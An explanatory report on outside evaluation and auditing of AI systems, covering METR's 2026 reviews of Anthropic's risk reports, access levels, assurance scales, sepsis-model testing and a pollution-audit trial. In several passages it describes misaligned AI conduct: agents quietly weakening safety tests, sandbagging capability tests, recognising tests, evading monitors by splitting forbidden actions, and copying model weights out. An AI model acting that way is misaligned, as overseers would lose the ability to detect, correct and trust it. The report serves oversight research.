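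A company that signs the Code's safety chapter agrees to have qualified, independent outside evaluators assess its model for systemic risk, with two exceptions. The evaluators need relevant technical expertise and must follow strict security and confidentiality rules. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises the access they should get, which can include:

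- the model's activations, the internal values it computes while processing a prompt
- gradients, which show how small changes to the model or its input would change the result
- logits, the scores it gives to each possible next piece of text
- its written reasoning
- the versions with the fewest safeguards

This access is much deeper than what a notified body gets at the start of an assessment. It suits tests of dangerous abilities, for which AISI also switched off the safeguards in Zero Energy. But these are examples of adequate access rather than a guaranteed minimum, so a company and an evaluator could still disagree about what is adequate. Outside evaluators have often had to work with limited access.

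One exception covers a model that is "similarly safe" to one that a company has already shown to comply with the Code. According to the encyclopaedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, this depends on whether the two models have similar benchmark results and other characteristics, such as architecture. Companies usually have this information only about their own models, so the exception will mainly help a company that updates a model it has already assessed.

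Repeating a full outside evaluation for every minor update would be wasteful. However, similar benchmark scores are weak evidence of similar safety. The joint government exercise showed that a model's score can vary greatly between cybersecurity benchmarks, so whether two models look alike could depend on the benchmark. The exception is safest when outsiders have fully evaluated the earlier model and the company compares the two on the most dangerous abilities. If each new model only had to resemble the previous one, small differences could add up to a large one that no outsider had examined.

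Under the Code's other exception, a company can release its model without any outside evaluation if it can't find a qualified evaluator after reasonable efforts. Few organisations can test for the most serious risks, so without this exception one busy evaluator could hold up a release. But the exception also weakens the company's incentive to start looking early or to offer terms that a good evaluator would accept. The rules for biometric systems are stricter, because a provider that needs a notified body and can't find one normally can't sell the system.

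Even a thorough outside evaluation of a model doesn't replace the assessment of a system built on it. The provider of a hiring tool would still have to check for itself that the tool treats disabled applicants fairly.

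## Outside review of frontier developers' risk claims and controls

The EU's Code of Practice calls for outside evaluation of the most advanced models. Some outside reviewers also examine a developer's whole argument that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, including the controls on how people use them. They judge whether the evidence supports the conclusion, and their judgement is harder for others to check than a test score.

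METR, a US non-profit that evaluates advanced AI, has done several of these reviews for Anthropic. In August 2026, Anthropic published a report on the risks from its Claude models. One section covers misalignment, meaning that a model has aims or habits its developers didn't intend. In its review of that section, published in October, METR agreed that the risk was probably low but found the evidence for this much too weak.

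### Anthropic's argument that the risk was low

The report runs to 186 pages and covers February to July 2026. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its rating of the misalignment risk from "very low" in the previous report to "low". The argument covers customers' use of the models and also their use inside Anthropic, where a misaligned agent might, for example, quietly weaken a safety test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides the argument into eight claims, which answer roughly these questions:

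| Question | Anthropic's answer |
|---|---|
| Could the models do serious harm without anyone noticing? | They are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities |
| How much harm would the misalignment that Anthropic knows about do? | The expected harm is low |
| Could a model be severely misaligned in general without Anthropic knowing? | Very unlikely |
| Could it be severely misaligned only in certain situations? | The expected harm is low |
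| Would the controls prevent a catastrophe? | Likely if the misalignment is known or limited to certain situations, "somewhat likely" if it is general and unknown |
| Has Anthropic considered the right dangers? | Its analysis of them is sufficient |
| Could somebody make a model misaligned on purpose? | The risk is low |

Anthropic gives four reasons for its answer to the third question: its experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, the way it trained the current models, and its tests of their alignment. Additional checks provide much less assurance if they share a weakness, and a misaligned model that could recognise tests might pass all of them. Anthropic acknowledges this limitation, noting that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

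Anthropic uses two kinds of internal controls. Asynchronous monitoring checks records of what agents have already done. Blocking controls act earlier, and include sandboxes (closed-off computing environments), reviews of proposed code changes, and classifiers that stop an action. Asynchronous monitoring can be good enough for a corrupted file, which somebody can restore, but it is little help once an agent has sent a copy of a model to an outside computer. The company therefore makes separate arguments about reversible and irreversible harm.

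The report also includes Claude's review of the argument. A model can find gaps in reasoning, but Claude's review is poor evidence of whether Claude itself can be trusted.

### What METR saw and on what terms

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. The reviewers describe their work as relatively lightweight. It was a critical reading of an argument, so they relied on Anthropic's account of its tests, monitoring and any incidents.

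This limits what they could have found. The August report's section on chemical and biological weapons disclosed that a classifier had an eleven-month gap, which Anthropic had failed to notice earlier. METR would have had no way to find the gap from a report written before Anthropic discovered it.

Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. METR made small changes in response to Anthropic's feedback, mostly to wording but also to improve part of its methodology. It didn't change any of its conclusions in the process.

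The veto still matters to anyone judging a company by its published reviews. If a company with a veto commissioned four reviews and blocked the harshest, the public would see three fairly good ones, and the reviewers could truthfully state in each that the company had redacted nothing.

### Why METR agreed with the conclusion but not the evidence

Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on the quality of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

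There is no contradiction here. A mechanic can agree that a car with a tiny engine won't do 200 km/h without having any confidence in its brakes. Some invented numbers show why it matters which reason a reviewer relies on. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model is capable of causing a catastrophe, a 10% chance that a capable model would try, and a 50% chance that the safeguards would then fail:

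0.01 × 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.0005, or one in 2,000

A reviewer who trusts only the first number can still conclude that the risk is at most 1%, even if the safeguards are useless. If the next model has an 80% chance of being capable enough and the other numbers stay the same, the risk is 4%, which is 80 times as high. The same reviewer can then conclude only that the risk is at most 80%. A low rating that depends on limited capabilities may therefore not hold for the next model.

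Even the judgement about capabilities needs some caution, because a model might deliberately do badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic acknowledges that its models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, and that capabilities might change suddenly as models grow. Anthropic and METR agree about several of the weaknesses, but METR gives them more weight.

METR had reached a similarly mixed conclusion in May, when it reviewed the section on automated research and development (R&D) in Anthropic's February report (METR, 2026). Anthropic had argued that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research in any field. Part of its evidence was a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected that the survey had too few respondents, that its questions were too coarse and poorly framed,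 and that earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

A single answer can matter in a small survey. If 15 randomly chosen staff all say that a model can't replace a researcher, as many as 18% of all staff could still disagree, at the usual 95% confidence level. A larger survey would measure opinion more precisely, but it wouldn't show whether the staff were right.

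METR also made the more basic objection that Anthropic had concentrated on full automation, even though a model that greatly speeds up research could be dangerous long before it can do all the work. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. The absence of such reports is reasonable evidence about a model on general release, but it would be almost worthless for a model that only the developer's staff can use.

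The May review also led Anthropic to plan changes to its report. METR published both its original review and a version that took those changes into account, but advised readers to use the original because it showed what an outsider thought of the argument before Anthropic revised it.

### What the public version left out

Anthropic withheld some examples from the public version of its August report. These examples led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

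For example, suppose a public report states that a monitor caught 18 of 20 bad actions planted by the company, or 90%. The internal version adds six real incidents that the monitor missed. These six aren't a random sample, so it would be wrong to combine them with the test results into a rate of 18 in 26. But they may all involve a trick that the planted tests left out, such as splitting a forbidden action into harmless-looking steps. In that case the 90% figure, though accurate for the test, would be a poor guide to how well the monitor works in real use.

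Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold such material, since a list of things a monitor misses would help anyone trying to get past it. It did publicly disclose some embarrassing facts. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August report, discusses an instance in which agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring or restrictions. A company can therefore be fairly candid and still give readers too favourable an impression. This is the best argument for having someone outside the company read the full version, and METR's review supports it with an example.

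### What each kind of access can reveal

Much of the debate about access goes back to a 2024 paper by Casper, Ezell and colleagues, *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. At the time, most outside audits of advanced models used black-box access. The paper compares this with white-box access to the model's inner workings and "outside-the-box" access to information about how the company built and deployed it.

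| Access | What the tester can do | A question it can help to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box: the public interface | Send prompts and read replies | Can an ordinary user get dangerous help? |
| White-box: model internals | Read activations, use gradients, train the model further | Does the model have a dangerous ability that it normally doesn't show? |
| Outside-the-box: records and staff | Read code, training details, logs and internal test results, and question staff | Was the monitor running in March, and did anyone act on its alerts? |

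A tester who has only the public interface must search for a successful attack mostly by trial and error. With access to the model's gradients, the tester can calculate which small changes to a prompt would make a forbidden answer more likely, try the best of them, and repeat. This finds many failures that guessing would miss. Users who have only the public interface may not be able to find the same attacks, but somebody who stole the model could.

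Further training can help reveal hidden abilities. Suppose a model answers 20% of a set of difficult virology questions correctly. The tester trains it briefly on a few dozen other virology questions, and its score rises to 70%. A few dozen examples could hardly have taught it that much, so it probably had the knowledge already and was refusing or underperforming. If the score stays at 20%, the result is inconclusive, because the model may lack the knowledge or the training may have failed to bring it out.

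Deeper access can also show reviewers that a model is less dangerous than it seems. Plausible laboratory instructions may alarm an outsider who hasn't seen the developer's experiments showing that they are useless.

A model's internals, however, help little in checking a claim about a company's controls. A reviewer can't tell from gradients whether anyone read an alert, and needs logs and people to question instead. METR had material of this kind for an earlier review, its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic supplied drafts with and without redactions, and METR also drew on internal documents, written answers and staff interviews.

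Early in 2026 METR extended this work to Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes this pilot, which examined the risk from misaligned agents inside the companies. The companies gave METR access to internal models, non-public information and the models' raw reasoning, the text that a model writes while working towards an answer. The October review drew on less evidence than these exercises. It's a little worrying that one confidential document was enough to lower METR's opinion of the monitoring, because more access might have lowered it further, or shown that the examples weren't typical.

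### The case for secrecy

Developers have serious reasons to limit access. Anyone who steals a model's parameters can run it without the company's safeguards. Descriptions of failed safety tests can help attackers, and training methods are very valuable to competitors. An evaluator that works for several developers might also unintentionally pass one company's ideas to another.

Casper, Ezell and colleagues propose technical, physical and legal protections. Testers could use an interface to request calculations on a model's internals without downloading its parameters. They could also work in a secure room at the company, under contracts that penalise leaks. These measures remove much of the security objection, but an interface may not support a test that its designers didn't expect, and testers who rely on the company's rooms and computers lose some independence.

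In October 2026 Anthropic adopted a version of the on-site approach. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team, five days before METR's review of the misalignment section came out. Jurkovic and colleagues had started under the old terms and didn't have this access. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety, so it will let evaluators see the material and publish reasoned conclusions about it. It says evaluators need expertise and independence, and shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate. It is also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

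EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can still require some redactions. In the article, Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, says that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Hugging Face was in early talks with Anthropic about evaluation work. Repeatable tests matter because another team could rerun a well-documented test of the monitor, but couldn't easily check an impression that six people formed from internal conversations and documents.

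METR published the first results on 5 November. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR received a private version of the August report and extensive other data from Anthropic. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated R&D. Such a threshold should prompt action before the danger arrives, so a company can correctly judge the present risk to be low and still be late in noticing that its models have crossed the threshold.

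The companion piece, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

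The October review rested on one document and appeared without redactions. The November assessment rested on far more evidence, but readers can see much less of it. The new access let METR check more of the company's claims, so its opinion is better informed, but the public has to take that opinion largely on trust.

The new terms did reduce the risk that readers wouldn't know material had been redacted. METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the missing material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Without that table, readers might have assumed that the published evidence was all METR had. They might then have thought its conclusions were poorly supported or, worse, that they had seen the full basis for them.

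METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. This makes the redactions a bigger problem. One trustworthy reader can report what clear evidence shows, but when experts could disagree about the evidence, it helps to have more than one of them examine it. A second evaluator, under the same duty of confidentiality, could examine the evidence separately and publish its own conclusion. If the two disagreed, the public would learn that the question was unresolved without learning any trade secrets.

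### Is METR independent enough?

Before any of these autumn reviews appeared, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was not one. Gyges was responding to a September essay in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to embed evaluators such as METR in the company. They would verify that Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its training processes. Amodei compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks.

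Gyges objects that METR has too few staff, isn't meaningfully independent, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. On independence, the essay quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR also works from a shared research centre that hosts some AI lab staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit.

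The objection about authority is the hardest to answer. A bank can't dismiss its supervisor, because the supervisor's powers come from the law, but METR is at Anthropic by invitation. If METR found a serious problem, it could publish a warning, subject to redaction, but it couldn't order Anthropic to stop using a model.

The objection about independence is weaker on the evidence so far. An evaluator anxious to please would probably not have called its host's report "far from adequate" while the host held a veto. But in May, October and November, METR criticised the evidence while agreeing with Anthropic that the risk was low. We can't tell from these reviews whether the risk really was low or whether the reviewers felt free to criticise a friendly company's reasoning but were reluctant to call the company dangerous. A case in which METR rejected a company's conclusion outright, and the company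 let it publish, would be much stronger evidence of independence.

Six people may also be too few to examine a company whose safety case alone fills 186 pages and whose agents produce far more records than six people could read.

### Assurance levels and minimum conditions

A "review" or "audit" can mean anything from reading a document to spending months inside a company. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, describes three purposes for outside assessments of advanced models: confirming a developer's claims, adding an independent method, and supplying expertise that the developer lacks. A short review may be enough to supply missing expertise but inadequate for confirming a developer's claims.

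Brundage and colleagues' 2026 paper on frontier AI auditing proposes a scale to show these differences. They argue that publishing more information can't create justified trust on its own, because much of what matters is legitimately confidential and takes expertise to interpret. They want auditors to have deep, secure access and to verify developers' claims about safety and security. The audits would cover more than the products on sale, since a company may be using a more capable model internally. The scale's four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) describe how much confidence such an audit can support. The last column of the table illustrates each level by applying it to a claim that a monitor checks everything a company's agents do.

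| Level | What the auditors do | What this might mean for the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Audit particular systems for a limited time, with some non-public information and considerable trust in what the company supplies | Read the company's test results and try the monitor on some examples |
| AAL-2 | Examine the organisation too, with wider access and more checking of its statements | Interview the staff who receive alerts and follow a sample of alerts to their outcome |
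| AAL-3 | Go deeper and rely much less on the company's good faith | Collect the logs themselves and look for agents that are missing from them |
| AAL-4 | Verify continuously, with methods that should withstand deliberate deception | Keep a separate, tamper-resistant record of computer use and compare it with the logs |

The first level is close to the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a starting point for frontier developers. They suggest the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The fourth would suit an international treaty, where rival governments might need proof that doesn't depend on trusting each other's companies. Auditors don't yet have all the tools the higher levels would require.

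METR's October review would be AAL-1 at best, because the reviewers read Anthropic's account without checking it against the company's systems. Embedded staff who can question employees and look at internal tools could get closer to AAL-2. A level describes how well the auditors checked, and a company can get a bad result at any level. Companies might still advertise "AAL-2" as though it were a safety rating.

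The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside evaluators that includes METR, has a simpler standard called AEF-1. Whereas the AALs set out a series of increasingly demanding levels, AEF-1 sets only minimum operating conditions for a third-party assessment, covering independence, access and transparency. Even a quite shallow assessment can meet these conditions if the evaluator is free to reach its own conclusion, has enough access to answer its question, and tells readers the terms it worked under.

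Both approaches would help a reader of METR's reviews. The AALs draw attention to how little the October reviewers could verify, and minimum conditions draw attention to Anthropic's veto, which could do harm however much access reviewers had. Shared minimum conditions also help evaluators negotiate. If one evaluator refuses a publication veto, a company can look for another that will accept it, but this gets harder when the evaluators have agreed on common terms. However, the forum's members can hold only themselves to the standard, so a developer can still hire an evaluator outside the forum.

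### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 the White House released its Accord on Super Intelligence, in which AI companies pledged to let outsiders assess their safeguards. Anthropic is among the signatories. The accord describes four layers of oversight:

1. The company monitors risks and sets up controls.
2. An internal team checks the controls and deals with the risks it identifies.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
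4. An independent committee of the board oversees the findings and the company's response.

Suppose a company uses a monitor to stop its agents from copying confidential files. The engineers who run the monitor are the first layer. The internal team plants forbidden actions to see whether the monitor catches them, and has the engineers fix what it misses. The outside evaluator tries actions that the internal team didn't think of, and checks whether the engineers made the repairs they promised. If the evaluator thinks the monitor is too weak and the engineers disagree, the board committee can decide whether to restrict the agents until somebody improves the monitor.

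The layers offer less protection than their number suggests if they all depend on the same information. If the engineers forget to connect one group of agents to the monitor, the internal team may test only the connected agents, the evaluator may work from the internal team's list, and the committee may read a summary of both reports. All four would miss the unconnected group. The evaluator is most useful when it can draw up its own list of agents, for example from the company's records of computer use.

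Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, welcomes the accord but sees a large gap in it, because it doesn't define who is qualified to do the outside assessment, what independence requires, or how companies and assessors should handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise in very different ways. One might give a technical team months of access and let it publish. The other might hire the firm that designed its controls, agree on a narrow scope that leaves out the main risks, and announce a favourable result.

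The phrase "auditor or evaluator" adds to the difficulty by grouping two roles. As with the accountants' certificate for agents, auditing controls and testing how a model behaves take different skills, and Desai warns that neither background qualifies someone to assess everything.

Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships before the work begins, defined criteria, and independent checks on the quality of assessments. Reports should state their scope, their limitations and any important findings. Desai also supports accreditation where appropriate, and warns that very expensive assessments would shut out smaller developers.

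The article discloses that Desai is the chief executive of Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance. Schellman would probably gain if companies had to hire accredited assessors, and research groups like METR might lose. This is a reason to be careful with the accreditation proposal, but it doesn't weaken the criticism of the accord. A promise to use an "independent" assessor means little until someone defines "independent", and METR's critics and supporters disagree about the definition.

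Anthropic's right to redact determined how much of METR's November evidence the public could read, regardless of METR's qualifications. A company's promise to use a qualified, independent assessor therefore needs to come with terms on access and publication, as well as definitions.

The board committee could help when an evaluator has to remove its best evidence from the published report, because committee members can still read the full version and ask the company to respond. The evaluator should report directly to the committee, rather than through the executives whose controls it has criticised. The committee also has to use its powers. Anthropic already had a trust that could ask for an outside review of its risk report, but according to *Anthropic Risk Report*, the trust hadn't done so for the August edition.

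## Who selects, pays and licenses the tester

METR works at Anthropic by invitation, and Anthropic can redact what METR publishes. A tester chosen and paid by somebody else might be harder on the company, but good evidence on this is rare. Outside testers usually have different data and a different definition of success as well as a different employer, and any of these could explain a lower score. These causes are hard to tell apart in the case of a hospital warning system from the US company Epic Systems. An experiment with pollution auditors in India separates them much better.

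### A sepsis warning that scored lower in a customer's test

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, and patients do better if doctors treat it early. More than half of US hospitals and health systems use software from Epic, which built a model that uses a patient's record to score the risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. Epic built it with data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

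Epic reported an area under the ROC curve (AUROC) of 0.76 to 0.83. IMDA's guide also uses this measure for filters. The AUROC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen hospital stay with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen stay without it, so a model that guesses gets 0.5.

In 2021 a team led by Andrew Wong published a test of a sepsis prediction tool on the records of 27,697 patients at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system. The tool's AUROC was only 0.63, according to the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

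The team counted a score of 6 or more as an alert. Over 38,455 hospital stays, the model flagged 843 of the 2,552 cases of sepsis, a sensitivity of 33%, and missed the other 1,709. It also flagged 6,128 stays without sepsis. Only 12% of the flagged stays involved sepsis, so staff would have had to examine about eight patients to find one case. Only 183 of the flagged sepsis cases involved patients who had not received antibiotics in time, the patients a warning can help most.

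Epic replied that a higher threshold would suit doctors and nurses because it would produce fewer false alarms (quoted in Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*). But it would also miss even more cases, and it would not change the AUROC, which takes every threshold into account.

This was second-party testing, because Michigan Medicine was a customer. The researchers could use the hospital's own records, and the hospital had good reason to find out whether the alerts worked.

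### Other explanations for the gap

The two tests differed in hospital, definition of sepsis and timing. Epic counted cases that hospitals had billed as sepsis, although billing practices vary. It dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used clinical criteria closer to those of US health agencies and left out scores that came too late to help. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but its definition wasn't the one that matters to hospitals or patients.

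Timing matters because the model used antibiotics as one of its inputs. When a doctor who suspects sepsis orders antibiotics, the score rises, and a test that counts this later score credits the model with a prediction the doctor had already made. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured this effect in 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine. They used the same model and records throughout and changed only which predictions counted.

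| Predictions that count | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged stays with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

A researcher with no ties to Epic could therefore have published 0.87, which is higher than Epic's best figure, or 0.47, which is slightly worse than guessing. Some of the drop may occur because the model has fewer test results early in a stay, but the range in the table is at least twice the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's.

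The model's performance also depends on the hospital. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals. The model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests of the first version produced AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83, a wider range than the gap between the Michigan team's result and Epic's.

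The choice of tester may still have mattered, because testers decide what to measure. A vendor can be satisfied with a score that agrees with hospital bills, while a hospital needs to know whether the warning arrives before its doctors act. The sepsis studies fit this explanation but can't confirm it, because nobody gave Epic and an outside tester the same records and let each design a test.

### What happened with the second version

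Outside testers do not always find lower scores than vendors. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the second version of Epic's model, released in 2022, on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. Epic staff had told them in an online meeting that the company's own tests gave AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.86. The outside tests gave 0.82, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.92, so the model scored above Epic's reported range at two of the four health systems. On the same data, the first version scored between 0.65 and 0.84.

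The new version addressed problems that outsiders had found in the old one, and it lost little accuracy when Wong and colleagues counted only predictions made before clinicians acted. This is a better argument for outside testing than the gap in 2021, because it shows that the criticism was specific enough for a developer to act on, regardless of who deserved credit for the difference in scores.

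The second version still raises many false alarms. At a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of flagged encounters involved sepsis, depending on the health system. The study may slightly overstate the model's performance because it took place after the alerts were live, and an alert can lead a doctor to order the cultures and antibiotics that then help to define a case of sepsis.

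A vendor and a critic could still truthfully report different AUROCs for the same model by choosing different sepsis definitions or patients. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the second version silently at the Mass General Brigham hospitals in Massachusetts. Its AUROC was 0.94, 0.89 or 0.85 under three standard definitions of sepsis. The choice of patients made an even bigger difference. About 68% of the encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission. Under the definition used to train the model, the AUROC was 0.89 for all patients and 0.75 for those admitted from the emergency department.

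### An experiment with pollution auditors

To learn whether it matters how testers are selected and paid, someone has to change those arrangements while keeping the measurements and methods the same. Researchers who study AI audits cite a trial that did this for factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. 3ie, a non-profit that supports evaluations of development policy, calls it the first randomised controlled trial of an environmental regulation.

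Factories in Gujarat chose and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution. The trial covered 473 plants in two industrial regions. The researchers picked 233 at random for a new system, and the others kept the old one. The new system made four changes:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
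3. An independent technical agency returned to a random sample of plants, usually within a couple of weeks, and measured the same pollutants at the same places. These visits are called back-checks.
4. In the second year, auditors also earned a bonus for accurate reports.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues published the results in 2013 in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They found that the old system was largely corrupt, with auditors systematically reporting emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. Under the new system, auditors reported more truthfully, and far fewer plants received a false report of compliance. The plants then cut their pollution, presumably because they could no longer count on a false report.

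The last finding is especially valuable for the debate about AI because most studies of audits examine only the reports. In Gujarat, better reports also led to less of the harm the audits were meant to control.

### What the trial can and cannot separate

The researchers assigned plants to the two systems at random, so the difference is unlikely to come from dirtier factories or worse managers in one group. This is a big advantage over the sepsis studies. The trial also shows that using a separate company is not enough to make an audit honest, because every auditor under the old system was a third party and the reports were still often false.

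Assignment, central payment and back-checks started together, so the trial can't show how much each contributed. For example, no group of plants had an assigned auditor without back-checks. The bonus started later, but comparing the two years doesn't isolate its effect, because by the second year auditors had also had time to learn how the checks worked.

Copying only part of the package would be risky. An auditor with a guaranteed flat fee has no reason to please the factory, but also little reason to climb the chimney to take readings. Without back-checks, some auditors might have stayed home and made up the numbers. The trial is good evidence for the four changes together, but much weaker evidence for random assignment or central payment alone.

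It also didn't compare outside auditors with a factory's own staff, so it doesn't settle the argument over self-assessment under the EU AI Act.

### Re-checking an AI audit

A back-check works in Gujarat because two people can measure the same plant's smoke. Suppose the limit is 150 units. If the auditor reports 145 and the agency measures 220 a week later, the auditor's reading may be wrong. Emissions vary, so one mismatch proves little, but an auditor whose readings are far too low at 15 plants out of 20 needs to explain why.

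AI testers often have no agreed measurement to repeat. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want are notoriously hard to build, and that there is little agreement on the key risks. If two honest auditors reported 0.87 and 0.47 for the sepsis model, a back-check would make one of them look dishonest. The safety classifiers in *RAG-Safety-Bench* disagreed just as widely when judging the same answers.

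A regulator could fix the definition in advance and make auditors keep the model version, inputs and outputs. Back-checks would then catch careless or invented results, but not a bad definition. An auditor who followed the instructions in the table's first row would earn an accuracy bonus for reporting 0.87, even though the model was of little use to doctors.

Bonuses are even harder to set for judgements such as METR's view that a risk is low, because nobody can measure the true probability of a catastrophe that hasn't happened. Rewarding evaluators for agreeing with one another would encourage them to guess the popular answer. A separate opinion from a second evaluator would be a better check.

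Some AI audits are much more like pollution readings. New York's impact ratio is calculated from recorded applications with simple arithmetic, and employers there hire their own auditors. The city could assign auditors to a random half of employers, pay those auditors from a pool, and have another firm recalculate a sample of the ratios from the original records. The trial would be smaller than Gujarat's because so few audits are published, but it would provide direct evidence on AI audits, which none of the current proposals can cite.

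### A clearinghouse or a common fund

*Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture to place evaluators inside the company, and that Anthropic said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a US federal clearinghouse to act as a neutral go-between for AI companies and auditors. It would oversee AI auditing firms, accredit those that met minimum standards, and assign them to audits. Companies that opted in would pay fees to finance the auditors, but they would not choose their auditor or pay it directly.

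These are the first two changes in the Gujarat trial, although a neutral assignment need not be random. Someone may have to choose auditors by expertise, since an expert in hacking tests may know nothing about medical devices. But there would then be a reason to lobby whoever matches auditors to companies. None of the memo's four main recommendations calls for routine back-checks, and nothing in the trial suggests that the other changes would work as well without them. An accreditor could add back-checks by repeating a random sample of each auditor's tests.

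The opt-in is a bigger weakness. In Gujarat, plants under the new system had to use their assigned auditor. An AI company that expected a bad result could stay out of the clearinghouse, and the public would see mostly good results. Companies would need a real advantage for joining, such as access to government contracts, or a disadvantage for staying out.

The Federation of American Scientists wants private auditors under federal oversight partly because, in its view, recent Supreme Court decisions have exposed federal agencies to more partisan influence. This is a fair reason not to have an agency do the testing, but the same pressure could affect an agency that chooses the testers, so the clearinghouse would need protection too. The memo also overstates the problem when it says that AI safety claims rely entirely on evaluations by companies or by vendors they select. The UK's AISI is a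 government body, and Michigan Medicine tested Epic's sepsis model without being selected by Epic.

An article in Tech Policy Press suggests a fund run by an independent non-profit instead. The fund would set the qualifications for independent assessors, such as a record in red teaming and strong internal security, and would approve a set of methods. This would keep the choice of assessors further from politicians. It might also ease the competition-law problems that can arise when rival companies pool their money. But a non-profit cannot force a company to join or hand over its records.

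### What the state laws require

Three US states passed laws on outside assessment in 2026. The laws differ greatly in what they require, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The coalition is an advocacy group that advised lawmakers on some of the bills.

| Law | Who has a duty | What the duty is |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers of frontier models | Have an independent third-party audit every year, and follow rules on access, record-keeping and publication |
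| California SB 813 | The state's Government Operations Agency | Convene working groups to set standards and procedures for independent verification organisations |
| California AB 1405 | AI auditors | Enter a state registry before offering or carrying out an AI audit |
| Virginia HB 797 | The legislature's Joint Commission on Technology and Science | Study the licensing of AI auditors and recommend legislation |

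Only Illinois requires developers to undergo audits. California aims to certify verifiers by 2028 (Stan, 2026, *California is deciding who may verify AI*). The state wants mandatory audits, but its lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls (Johnson, 2026, *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*). A Virginia bill to create licences could come in early 2027.

The Illinois law avoids the problem of companies opting out, and the public could learn more under its publication rules than from Singapore's confidential tests. But the coalition's description suggests that developers still arrange their own audits, as factories did under Gujarat's old system. The state could keep the annual audit requirement and assign the auditors itself.

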